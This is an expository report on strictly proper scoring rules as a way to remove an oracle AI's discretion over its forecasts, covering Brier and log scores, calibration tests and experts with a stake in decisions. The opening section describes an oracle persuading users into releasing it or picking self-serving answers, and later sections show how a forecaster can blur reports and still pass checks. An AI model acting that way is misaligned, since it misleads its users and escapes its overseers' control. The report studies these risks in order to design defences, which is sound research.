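# Strictly proper scoring rules as a way to remove an AI forecaster's discretion

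## How a strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities

An oracle AI only answers questions or makes predictions. Some researchers favour this design for safety, because a system that cannot spend money, send messages or run machinery affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that even in a perfect box with no other outlet, a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could trick or persuade its users into giving it more control. In their simple model, the oracle picks one output from a long list. At least one output eventually leads to its release, and release brings the highest reward, so the oracle picks that output.

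The problem can arise even without an escape. A manager who asks an oracle how to respond to a rival's price cut would accept any of a dozen sensible replies, which lead to different actions. An oracle that prefers some outcomes to others could choose the reply that suits it, and nobody could fault the choice. A forecaster has discretion when it can choose among reports that its users would all accept, or that would score equally or almost equally well.

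Questions about probability seem to leave a forecaster less discretion. If it has a definite opinion about the chance of rain tomorrow, only one number expresses that opinion. A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if the honest number scores higher, on average, than any other. If the forecaster's reward is its score under such a rule, and it maximises that reward, it has no choice about which number to report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, suggest that such rules could serve as the objective of an oracle AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke use one in a design of their own.

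### Brier's rain forecasts

The idea comes from meteorology and is much older than the worry about AI. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border traces rough probabilities in weather forecasts to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. E. B. Garriott, an American critic of the time, thought they would only confuse the public.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a problem for forecasters at the US Weather Bureau whose superiors score their forecasts. Such a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather, so he may forecast something other than what he expects. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a scoring scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He doubted that one existed for forecasts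 in general, but thought one was possible for forecasts stated as probabilities.

Brier's score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, for a total penalty between 0 and 2. Most later writers count the squared gap for a yes-or-no event only once, which halves the penalty. Putting a minus sign in front turns the penalty into a reward. In the rest of this report, "Brier score" means this halved version with the minus sign, so higher scores are better.

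Brier scored ten actual forecasts from a stretch in which it rained three times. In reward form, they averaged about −0.095. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have averaged −0.21, and one who said 20% every time, based on a slightly inaccurate climate record, would have averaged −0.22. The score therefore rewarded forecasters for telling wet periods from dry ones, and a little for knowing that the whole stretch was wetter than usual.

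Brier's argument does not prove that forecasters can't game the score. He showed that a forecaster who must give the same probability every time scores best by giving the observed frequency of rain. Beyond that case, he expected forecasters to learn quickly from experience not to give probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them. Border found the argument hard to follow. An oracle AI requires a result about a single forecast and a single belief, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

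### Why the obvious reward fails

A forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports the probability r. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's expected score for reporting r is p times the score r receives when y = 1, plus 1−p times the score r receives when y = 0.

A natural first attempt is to pay 1−|r−y|, so that the forecaster loses a point for each point of distance from the outcome. A report of 70% earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. Now take a forecaster who believes 70%. Its expected reward from reporting r is

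0.7r + 0.3(1−r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which rises all the way to r=1. The honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of 100% earns 0.70. A forecaster who believes anything above one half does best by claiming certainty that the event will happen, and one who believes anything below one half does best by claiming that it cannot. At exactly one half every report from 0 to 100% earns 0.5, so the forecaster can say whatever it likes at no cost.

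In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference on the subject, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show that the linear score for continuous quantities, despite its intuitive appeal, can reward a forecaster for misreporting its beliefs. They also examine a criterion that statisticians were using to choose between predictive models, and find that a forecaster maximises it by reporting a single value with no uncertainty, whatever its real beliefs.

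A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief the forecaster might hold, no report has a higher expected score than that belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Only a strictly proper rule removes the forecaster's discretion, because a rule that is merely proper can give other reports the same expected score as the honest one. For example, as Border remarks, a rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper. The zero-one score is a less trivial case. It gives 1 if the outcome that the forecast called more likely occurs, 0 if the other does, and 0.5 if the forecast is 50%. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.7 whether it reports 70%, 51% or 99%. The zero-one score is therefore proper, but this forecaster can report any probability above 50% without lowering its expected score.

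### The Brier score and the log score

Under the Brier score the reward is −(r−y)². If the event happens the forecaster gets −(1−r)², and if it does not, −r². The expected reward is therefore

−p(1−r)² − (1−p)r² = −p + 2pr − r² = −(r−p)² − p(1−p).

The report affects only the first term on the right, since the second depends only on the belief. The first term is zero when r=p and negative otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one. For a forecaster who believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.21, while reporting 100% gives −0.30.

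The proof depends on the forecaster's belief, not the real frequency of rain. A forecaster that is badly wrong about the weather still maximises the score it expects by reporting the probability it believes. Over many forecasts it will score worse than a better-informed rival, so the same formula can both encourage honesty and measure skill.

The log score pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened: ln r if the event happens, ln(1−r) if it does not. The expected score is p ln r + (1−p) ln(1−r). To find its peak, differentiate with respect to r:

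p/r − (1−p)/(1−r) = (p−r) / (r(1−r)).

The denominator is positive for every r strictly between 0 and 1, so the expression is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p. The expected score rises until r=p and then falls, so the honest report is again the only one that maximizes it. The same holds for a forecaster who is certain, since ln r is greatest at r=1 and ln(1−r) is greatest at r=0. Border credits the proof to I. J. Good, whose paper appeared shortly after Brier's.

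The table gives the expected rewards of a forecaster who believes 70%, for six possible reports.

| Report | Linear reward | Zero-one score | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

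Only the last two columns have their single highest value in the 70% row, though the peak is fairly flat, and a ten-point misreport lowers the expected Brier score by just 0.01. The two rules differ at the extremes. The Brier score can't fall below −1, while the log score is negative infinity for a forecaster who declares an event certain and turns out to be wrong.

Both rules extend to questions with more than two answers. The forecaster spreads its probability over an outcome space, a list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility. The log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps over all the outcomes, as Brier did. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule, up to rescaling, that depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. It is also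 the most widely used in AI because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

### Every such rule comes from a convex curve

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of strictly proper scoring rules, all of which can be described with the same kind of chart. For a fixed report r, the expected score plotted against the belief p is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers. Under the Brier score, the line for a report of 70% runs from −0.49 at p=0 to −0.09 at p=1, and the line for a report of 100% runs from −1 to 0. If the lines for all possible reports are drawn on one chart, a forecaster with belief p gets the best expected score from the report whose line is highest at p.

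The upper edge of all these lines is a curve, G(p), the best expected score that a forecaster with belief p can get. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for report r touches the curve only at p=r, so the curve has no straight stretches and is strictly convex.

The construction also runs backwards, which makes it a recipe. Take any strictly convex curve G on the interval from 0 to 1. For each report r, draw the tangent to the curve at r and read off its height at the two ends. Those heights are the scores:

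if the event happens, G(r) + (1−r)G′(r);

if it does not, G(r) − rG′(r).

Here G′(r) is the slope at r. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it will serve. Weighting the two scores by p and 1−p gives an expected score of G(r) + (p−r)G′(r), which is the height of the tangent above the point p. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster reaches the curve only by reporting r=p. The loss from misreporting is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent:

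G(p) − G(r) − (p−r)G′(r).

For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1−p) and the gap is (r−p)², which matches the earlier algebra. For the log score, G(p) is p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Swapping the belief and the report changes this second gap. A forecaster who believes 50% and reports 90% expects to score 0.51 worse than by reporting honestly, while one who believes 90% and reports 50% expects to score 0.37 worse. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, for yes-or-no events, a gap that is the same in both directions has to be a multiple of the squared difference, as it is for the Brier score.

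The theorem took about fifty years to reach its present form. The computer scientist John McCarthy published it without a proof in 1956, and Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler proved it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) treats their version as the complete characterisation. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of two possible weather outcomes. McCarthy added that he himself had lost interest and never understood the issue. The tangent argument above handles that case directly.

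In 1989, Mark Schervish published a result that shows how strictly proper rules differ from one another. Imagine many people who will act on the forecast, each with a threshold. One carries an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds 20%, and another cancels a concert if it exceeds 60%. Suppose the forecaster believes p and reports r. The misreport misleads people with thresholds between r and p, and the harm to each is proportional to the distance between their threshold and p. A proper scoring rule penalizes the forecaster for the weighted sum of this harm over all thresholds, and each rule has its own weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1−q)), so it puts far more weight on decisions that depend on very small or very large probabilities. The zero-one score puts all its weight on the threshold of one half, so a misreport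 on the same side of one half as p incurs no penalty. A rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. Choosing a rule for an oracle AI therefore also means choosing which of its users' decisions matter most.

### What an honest forecaster still gains and loses

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, but it can still expect a higher score from some beliefs than from others. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects −0.25 when it believes an event has a 50% probability, −0.09 when it believes 90%, and 0 when it is certain. The expected log score is also lowest at 50% and highest at 0 and 100%. Every strictly proper rule has this property to some degree because an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of its belief, so it cannot be constant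 and is highest at 0 or 100%.

An honest forecaster expects a better Brier score when it is more certain, so the score also rewards learning. Suppose a forecaster at 50% can look at a satellite image that will move its belief to 90% or 10%, with equal chances. Looking raises its expected score from −0.25 to −0.09. McCarthy's 1956 paper was largely about this incentive to learn. In McCarthy's description, the client first has to get the weatherman to reveal his real probabilities, and then to run the experiments that the client would run if the client bore their cost. McCarthy's solution was for the client to sell the weatherman the client's business, along with a fair side bet on the weather.

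The same unevenness gives a forecaster a stake in which situation it faces, and the size and direction of that stake depend on details that don't affect the incentive to be honest. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive a rule from the curve p², which for a yes-or-no event pays 2ry − r². It differs from the Brier score only by y², which the report cannot affect, so any given misreport lowers the expected score by the same amount under both rules. But an honest forecaster that is sure the event will happen expects a score of 1 under this rule, while one that is sure it won't happen expects 0. Under the Brier score, both expect 0. Adding a bonus for one outcome keeps a strictly proper rule strictly proper, but gives the forecaster a reason to prefer that outcome.

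### The assumptions

A forecaster's preferences about the outcome do no harm as long as it cannot act on them. In the proofs above, p stays fixed while r varies, and only the score counts. Both simplifications depend on five assumptions.

- Somebody other than the forecaster fixes the question. A forecaster that could pick its own questions would be comparing heights of the curve G at different beliefs, and would have a reason to prefer questions whose answers it already knows. At the Weather Bureau the experimental forecasts that Brier scored concerned rain in set six-hour periods.

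- The outcome space is fixed before the forecast, and its entries exclude one another and cover every case. Brier made this a condition of his formula. Rain and no rain satisfy it easily, but many economic and political questions allow more than one way of cutting up the possibilities.

- Somebody observes the outcome and records it correctly, whatever the report was. Otherwise the score has nothing to attach to. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work: the answer is informative only if, on the occasions that determine the oracle's reward, someone goes on to test the treatment.

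- The forecaster cares only about its expected score. Border states this outright, and it is a strong condition. A forecaster that dislikes risk may shade its report to avoid the worst outcomes. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* analyses an agent that weights probabilities unevenly when it evaluates a gamble, and shows that such an agent reports its distorted weights in place of its beliefs. If the questioner knows the distortion, the true belief can still be worked out from the report. The condition also fails if the employer rewards something computed from the score and not the score itself. Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging fades as the number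 of independent forecasts grows. For an AI there is a prior question of whether it has beliefs to report at all. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that it does.

- The report does not affect the event. If p itself moves when r moves, the forecaster is no longer comparing points on one vertical line of the chart, and the algebra no longer shows that honesty is best. Saying that there is a 70% chance of rain does not bring rain, whereas a published forecast of a share price can move the price.

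## Weather forecasts that pass a calibration check

A popular way to judge a forecaster is to compare its stated probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on close to 70% of the days on which it announced a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability it announced. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, credit this definition to the statistician Philip Dawid and mention its use in studies of prediction markets and in Philip Tetlock's long study of political pundits. Tetlock's optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and his pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

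A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them will be calibrated in the long run. Many other forecasts are calibrated too, so a forecaster that only has to pass this check keeps much of its discretion.

### Rain that tends to persist

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In the long run, half of all days are wet.

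In a ten-day example, one forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on the other five. It rains on four of the 80% days and one of the 20% days. Another forecaster announces 60% on five days and 40% on the other five, and it rains on three of the 60% days and two of the 40% days. Both forecasters pass a calibration test that allows an average gap of 0.1 between the forecast probability and the observed frequency of rain.

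The 60/40 forecaster can stay calibrated indefinitely by choosing between its two forecasts at random. When the true chance of rain is 80%, it announces 60% two times in three and 40% otherwise. When the true chance is 20%, it announces 40% two times in three and 60% otherwise. Two thirds of its 60% days then have a true chance of 80% and one third have 20%, for an average of 60%. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is also calibrated, because it rains on half the days.

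Jain and Perchet also include a forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. This forecaster fails the calibration check because it rains on only 80% of the days given a 100% forecast.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The Brier score ranks these forecasters differently, and a little algebra shows why. Group the days by the forecast r. Let f(r) be the share of wet days in that group, and f the share of wet days overall. Within a group, the outcomes scatter around f(r) with variance f(r)(1−f(r)), so the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is

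(r−f(r))² + f(r)(1−f(r)).

Averaged over all days, the second term equals f(1−f) minus the average of (f(r)−f)². In reward form,

Brier score = −average of (r−f(r))² + average of (f(r)−f)² − f(1−f).

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this three-way split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The first average is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when it is not. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the climate. The long-run values in the rain example are as follows.

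| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (honest) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 60% and 40% (blurred) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

A calibration check uses only the first column of numbers. The blurred forecaster scores 0.08 a day worse on average than the honest one, which matches the earlier result that a misreport worsens the expected score by (r−p)². Its forecasts miss the true chance by 20 points two-thirds of the time and by 40 points one-third of the time, so the average loss is ⅔ × 0.04 + ⅓ × 0.16 = 0.08.

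The overconfident forecaster fails the check but outscores both of the vague forecasters that pass. Its fault is also easier to repair. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix calibration but can't improve resolution. A reader who notices the overconfident forecaster's pattern can recover the honest forecasts by reading "100%" as 80% and "0%" as 20%, but can't tell from a vague forecast of 60% whether the true chance that day was 80% or 20%.

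*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) turns this repair into a day-by-day procedure, which replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run this improves the Brier score by at least the calibration error, even if an adversary picks the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that it is better to test experts by the Brier score than by calibration alone. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores can be split in a similar way. Better-informed forecasts gain through the resolution term.

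### What an informed expert can hide

Jain and Perchet study an expert who has a reason to blur forecasts, because the expert's income depends on what a user does after reading them. The expert knows the true probability each day. The user knows nothing about how the outcomes are generated and checks the expert's record for calibration. As long as the record passes, the user believes each forecast and acts on it. If the record fails, the user ignores the forecast and the expert incurs a penalty.

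Jain and Perchet work out exactly which forecasts can pass in the long run when the statistics of the process are stable over time. The expert may pool days with different true probabilities, in any proportions, as long as the forecast for each pool is the pool's average true probability. The result is called a mean-preserving contraction of the honest forecasts. The 60/40 forecasts and the constant 50% forecast are both examples.

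The expert can therefore choose whichever blurring benefits them most. Jain and Perchet prove that no other strategy does better if the penalty for failing is large enough. Failing occasionally could leave a more favourable mix of days on which the record passes, but the gain is at most proportional to the share of days on which the expert fails, so a large penalty outweighs it. The allowed error also has to shrink slowly enough that honest forecasters rarely fail by bad luck.

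The most the expert can earn is what economists call the persuasion value, which is the income a sender could get by committing in advance to the best rule for turning private knowledge into messages. Such a commitment is usually hard to make credible, but the calibration test makes it credible here because the user checks only whether average outcomes match the forecasts.

Jain and Perchet apply the theorem to a platform that forecasts whether a market will be in a high or low state. The state persists from one day to the next with probability 0.95, so the honest forecast of a high market is 95% after a high day and 5% after a low day. The platform benefits from vague forecasts because users stay on the site gathering information until they are 95% confident, and from bold forecasts because they improve its reputation. With suitable weights on these two benefits, the platform does best by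 announcing 85% and 15% instead.

To stay calibrated, it announces 85% on eight ninths of the days when the true chance is 95%, and 15% on the rest. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% on eight ninths of the days and 85% on the rest. The market is then high on 8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 5% = 85% of the days with a forecast of 85%. If reputation mattered more, the forecasts would move towards 95% and 5%. They could never go beyond those values, because a calibrated forecast equals the average true chance on the days it is announced, and that average must lie between 5% and 95%.

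A user who invests whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the right choice on 95% of days if the forecasts are honest, but on only 85% if they are the platform's. Jain and Perchet show that for each forecast, no fixed action would have done better in hindsight than acting on the forecast, so the user has no reason to complain based on the record. The honest forecasts do have a better average Brier score, at −0.0475 compared with −0.1275 for the platform's.

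The problem remains if the user replaces the calibration check with a learning algorithm that ignores the stated numbers and, after each message, plays whatever action has done best so far following that message. Jain and Perchet prove that the expert's average payoff against such a user can be at least as high as under the calibration test, and they construct a case where it is higher. In the first half of the game, the expert sends "low" when the chance is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, then it swaps the two messages. The user's running totals for each action adjust slowly, so for a while after the swap the user takes actions that suit the expert. The expert's average payoff is 28/11, or about 2.5, compared with 2 under the calibration test.

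### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

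*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a short rule that is almost identical to the original. Suppose the forecaster may use only the forecasts 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each the midpoint of a ten-point interval. For each forecast, the forecaster records how often it has rained on the days that forecast was used. Each day the forecaster follows two steps.

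1. If the record for some forecast lies inside that forecast's own interval, announce that forecast. An unused forecast counts as being on target.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained too often on the days with the lower one and too rarely on the days with the higher one. Draw lots between them.

Step 2 always finds a pair. The interval around 5% starts at zero, so if that forecast is off target, it must have rained too often on the 5% days. By the same reasoning, if the 95% forecast is off target, it must have rained too rarely on the 95% days. So somewhere from 5% to 95%, a forecast with too much rain must sit directly below one with too little.

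The forecaster picks one of the two forecasts at random, with odds that depend on their past errors. Suppose the pair is 45% and 55%, whose intervals meet at 50%, and the forecaster has announced each 20 times. It rained on 12 of the 45% days, two more than half, and on 9 of the 55% days, one fewer than half. The forecaster gives each forecast a probability proportional to the other's error, so it announces 55% with probability 2/3 and 45% with probability 1/3.

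If it rains, the forecaster has either cut the 55% error by half a day or added half a day to the 45% error. The sum of the two squared errors, which started at 5, is now either 4.25 or 7.25. If it stays dry, the sum is either 6.25 or 3.25. Weighted by the chance of each forecast, the average is 5.25 in both cases. In general, the sum of squared errors grows by at most 1 a day on average, so after T days it is at most about T. The errors therefore grow no faster than the square root of T and shrink toward zero as a share of all days, leaving only the error from rounding to the nearest permitted forecast.

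Hart's proof is less explicit but shows that 1,000 days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 10%. If the forecaster knew the strategy of whoever controls the weather, it could announce the resulting probabilities. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every possible opponent.

The forecaster must randomise, because any method that doesn't will fail the calibration check on some sequence of outcomes. The forecast must also stay secret until the outcome is settled. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the counterexample of an agent who sees the forecast first and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which produces a calibration error of at least 50%.

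A forecaster who wants to influence people can still benefit from knowing the process. Jain and Perchet show that an uninformed expert facing an unknown process like the rain can guarantee roughly the same payoff as an expert who reveals nothing. An informed expert can choose any of the blurrings and often gets a higher payoff.

### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

A more demanding check can catch these forecasts if the user already suspects the pattern they miss. In the rain example, a user who looks separately at the days after rain catches both the constant 50% forecast and the 60/40 forecasts, because it rains on 80% of those days whatever the forecast. Foster and Vohra describe a general version of this check, in which a list of rules picks out subsets of days and the forecasts must match the frequencies on each subset. A forecaster can pass any countable list of such rules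 without any prior knowledge, even a list of all the rules that a computer could run. The guarantee is that, in the distant future, the forecaster's past forecasts will be consistent with the data.

Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass other kinds of test too. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass it as well. This is easiest to see with a one-day test, which must pass nearly everyone if it has to pass every honest forecaster. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to tests that use the entire infinite record of daily forecasts and outcomes, apart from some so irregular that constructing them requires the axiom of choice.

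In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) found a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. The test requires more than daily forecasts. Before any data arrive, the expert must hand over a complete theory, which gives a probability of rain after every possible history.

The test starts from a fixed list of weather sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of some sequence on the list. Around each listed sequence, it draws a neighbourhood of sequences that agree with it for a certain number of days. This number depends on the theory and is large enough that, under the theory, all the neighbourhoods together have a tiny probability once the listed sequences are excluded. The tester repeats this with ever smaller probabilities, and rejects the theory if the actual weather is not on the list but falls inside the neighbourhoods every time.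 The test has no chance of rejecting a true theory. But however an ignorant expert randomizes the choice of theory, there are weather sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail.

These sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but they may be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the test is likely to catch an ignorant expert or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they do not recommend using the test. A modified version can reject a theory after finitely many days, but a verdict isn't guaranteed by any fixed date. Their other results imply that an ignorant expert can pass any test with a fixed deadline, even one that examines a complete theory.

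They motivate the test with a contract in which a client pays for the theory and imposes a larger penalty if the test rejects it. If ignorant experts can pass the test, even the most cautious of them will sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, ask whether a client could design payments to attract every expert and deter at least some charlatans. If expertise means already knowing the probabilities, no contract based on the report and the outcome can do this, including one that pays by a scoring rule.

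The answer changes if expertise means being able to find out more. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, a client pays a forecaster 7 to name the less likely of two outcomes, and charges 16 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to lose 1. An expert who starts with the same belief can run a pilot study before answering, which cuts the chance of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. The expert therefore expects to gain 1, less the cost of the study. A charlatan with confident beliefs will still accept the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan without deterring every expert.

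### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Since 2024, several groups have tried to improve calibration measures, which quantify how far a forecasting record is from being calibrated. The most common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between each forecast and how often the event happened on the days with that forecast. On a finite record, it can give a forecaster who reports the probabilities it believes a worse score than one who misreports them.

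Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, illustrate this with three blocks of days: days with a 50% chance of rain, then days certain to be dry, then days certain to be wet. Suppose 55 of the first 100 days are wet. An honest forecaster that announced 50% on those days has a small calibration error. A dishonest one also announces 50% on ten of the days that are certain to be dry. It then has 55 wet days among the 110 it gave 50%, so its calibration error is zero. Under the Brier score, each of those ten misreports would have added a penalty of 0.25.

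*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that all the existing calibration measures for forecasts made one after another are far from truthful. It proposed a new measure under which honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) solves the simpler problem in which the forecaster makes all its forecasts before seeing any outcome. Under earlier measures, a forecaster could replace all its forecasts with their average and never look worse calibrated. For each threshold, the new measure splits the forecasts into those below it and the rest. In each group, it squares the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result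 over all thresholds. When outcomes are independent, the expected result is the same error calculated with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus a term that the reports can't affect. Honest reports reduce that error to zero.

For forecasts made one after another, Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can be perfectly truthful if it also goes to zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. An honest forecaster can be unlucky. Suppose a run of days with a 50% chance of rain all stay dry, and an equally long run of certain rain follows. A forecaster who keeps announcing 50% will look perfectly calibrated, while one who honestly switches to 100% will look badly miscalibrated. Such runs are extremely rare, so the incentive to misreport can be made extremely small. One of their constructions does this by adding a small multiple of the squared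 error, or Brier penalty.

These measures remove the incentive to polish a record, but they barely discourage blurring. Suppose each of T independent days is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. Under the measure of Hartline and colleagues, the expected error is 0.16/T for honest forecasts and 0.24/T for forecasts blurred to 60% and 40%. Over 1,000 days, the difference is 0.00008. Any calibration measure will have this weakness, because it must go to zero for every calibrated forecaster as the record grows, and a forecaster who blurs this way is calibrated. Under the Brier score, the difference stays at 0.08 per forecast for a record of any length.

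### What a score leaves unknown

A strictly proper score therefore separates the honest forecaster from the blurred, constant and overconfident ones. If the score is the forecaster's whole reward, blurring reduces that reward by 0.08 a day, even if nobody notices.

Someone who inspects only the score may not be able to tell whether a forecaster is withholding information. In a climate where the weather repeats with probability 0.6, the honest forecasts are 60% and 40%, and their average score is −0.24. A skilled forecaster that withholds most of the information it has in the more predictable climate gets the same score, calibration error and resolution. There is also no fixed standard for a good score. Foster and Hart note that if each day is an independent coin flip, no forecaster can expect to do better than −0.25 in the long run.

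To tell the two cases apart, an inspector needs a benchmark for the score, such as a rival forecaster or a simple rule. In the rain example, a rule of forecasting 80% after rain and 20% otherwise would score −0.16, which would show that the forecaster had blurred its forecasts. On questions where the forecaster knows far more than anyone else, there may be no such benchmark.

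## An expert with a stake in the decision

The proofs for strictly proper rules assume that a forecaster cares only about its score. Many forecasters also care about what people do with the forecast. In Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), a company's chief strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to meet high demand. The officer will fund development only if the probability is above some threshold. The division head gains influence if development goes ahead, though she may lose some of it if the product fails. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate demand, and the scoring rule has to lower her expected score by more than she expects to gain from exaggerating.

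### What a small misreport costs

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the division head believes 48%. An honest report ends the project, and a report of 51% saves it. Under the Brier score, the honest report has an expected score of −0.2496 and the false one −0.2505, so lying lowers the expected score by 0.0009 points. Under the log score, lying lowers it by about 0.0018.

Both figures are gaps between the rule's convex curve G and its tangent. For small misreports the gap is about

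½G″(p)(r−p)²,

where G″(p) is the rate at which the slope of the curve changes at p. For the Brier score G″ is 2 everywhere, so the loss is exactly (r−p)². For the log score G″ is 1/(p(1−p)), which is about 4 near 50% and much larger near 0 and 100%. A one-point misreport costs about 0.0002 under the log score at a belief of 50%, and 0.0009 if the forecaster believes 5% and reports 6%.

The expected loss grows with the square of the misreport, so a misreport one tenth the size lowers the expected score by one hundredth as much. A modest outside interest can therefore move a forecaster's report far from the forecaster's belief. If development is worth 0.01 Brier points to the division head, one hundredth of the difference between the best and worst possible scores, she will accept a misreport of up to 0.10, since 0.10² = 0.01. She will then report just over 50% whenever her belief is between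 40% and 50%.

The company would need her record on thousands of similar questions to detect the loss, because chance affects her score much more. Compared with an honest 48%, a report of 51% scores 0.0303 higher if demand turns out high and 0.0297 lower if it doesn't. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.03 per question, more than thirty times the expected loss of 0.0009. Over n independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average is 0.03/√n, so the expected loss equals two standard errors when n is about (2 × 0.03/0.0009)², or roughly 4,400. Even then, the observed loss would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

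This comparison also requires somebody who knows that the honest forecast was 48%. A calibration check doesn't require that, and it takes only about 1,100 questions to tell a frequency of 48% from one of 51%. But the division head can pass the check dishonestly by pooling products with different chances under one forecast, like the expert in Jain and Perchet's model. If she reports 51% for equal numbers of products with a 48% chance and a 54% chance, her record stays calibrated and the company develops all of them.

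### Deducting the expert's gain

A company that knows what the division head stands to gain can take it out of her pay. Boutilier's compensation rule pays

S(r, y) − b(d, y),

where S is an ordinary proper score and b(d, y) is what the company's decision d is worth to the expert if the outcome is y. The expert already receives b(d, y) from the decision itself, so her total is the score alone. In the example, the company pays the Brier score and deducts 0.01 whenever it develops the product. Without the deduction, a report of 51% gives her an expected total of −0.2405, which beats the honest −0.2496. With the deduction, it gives her −0.2505.

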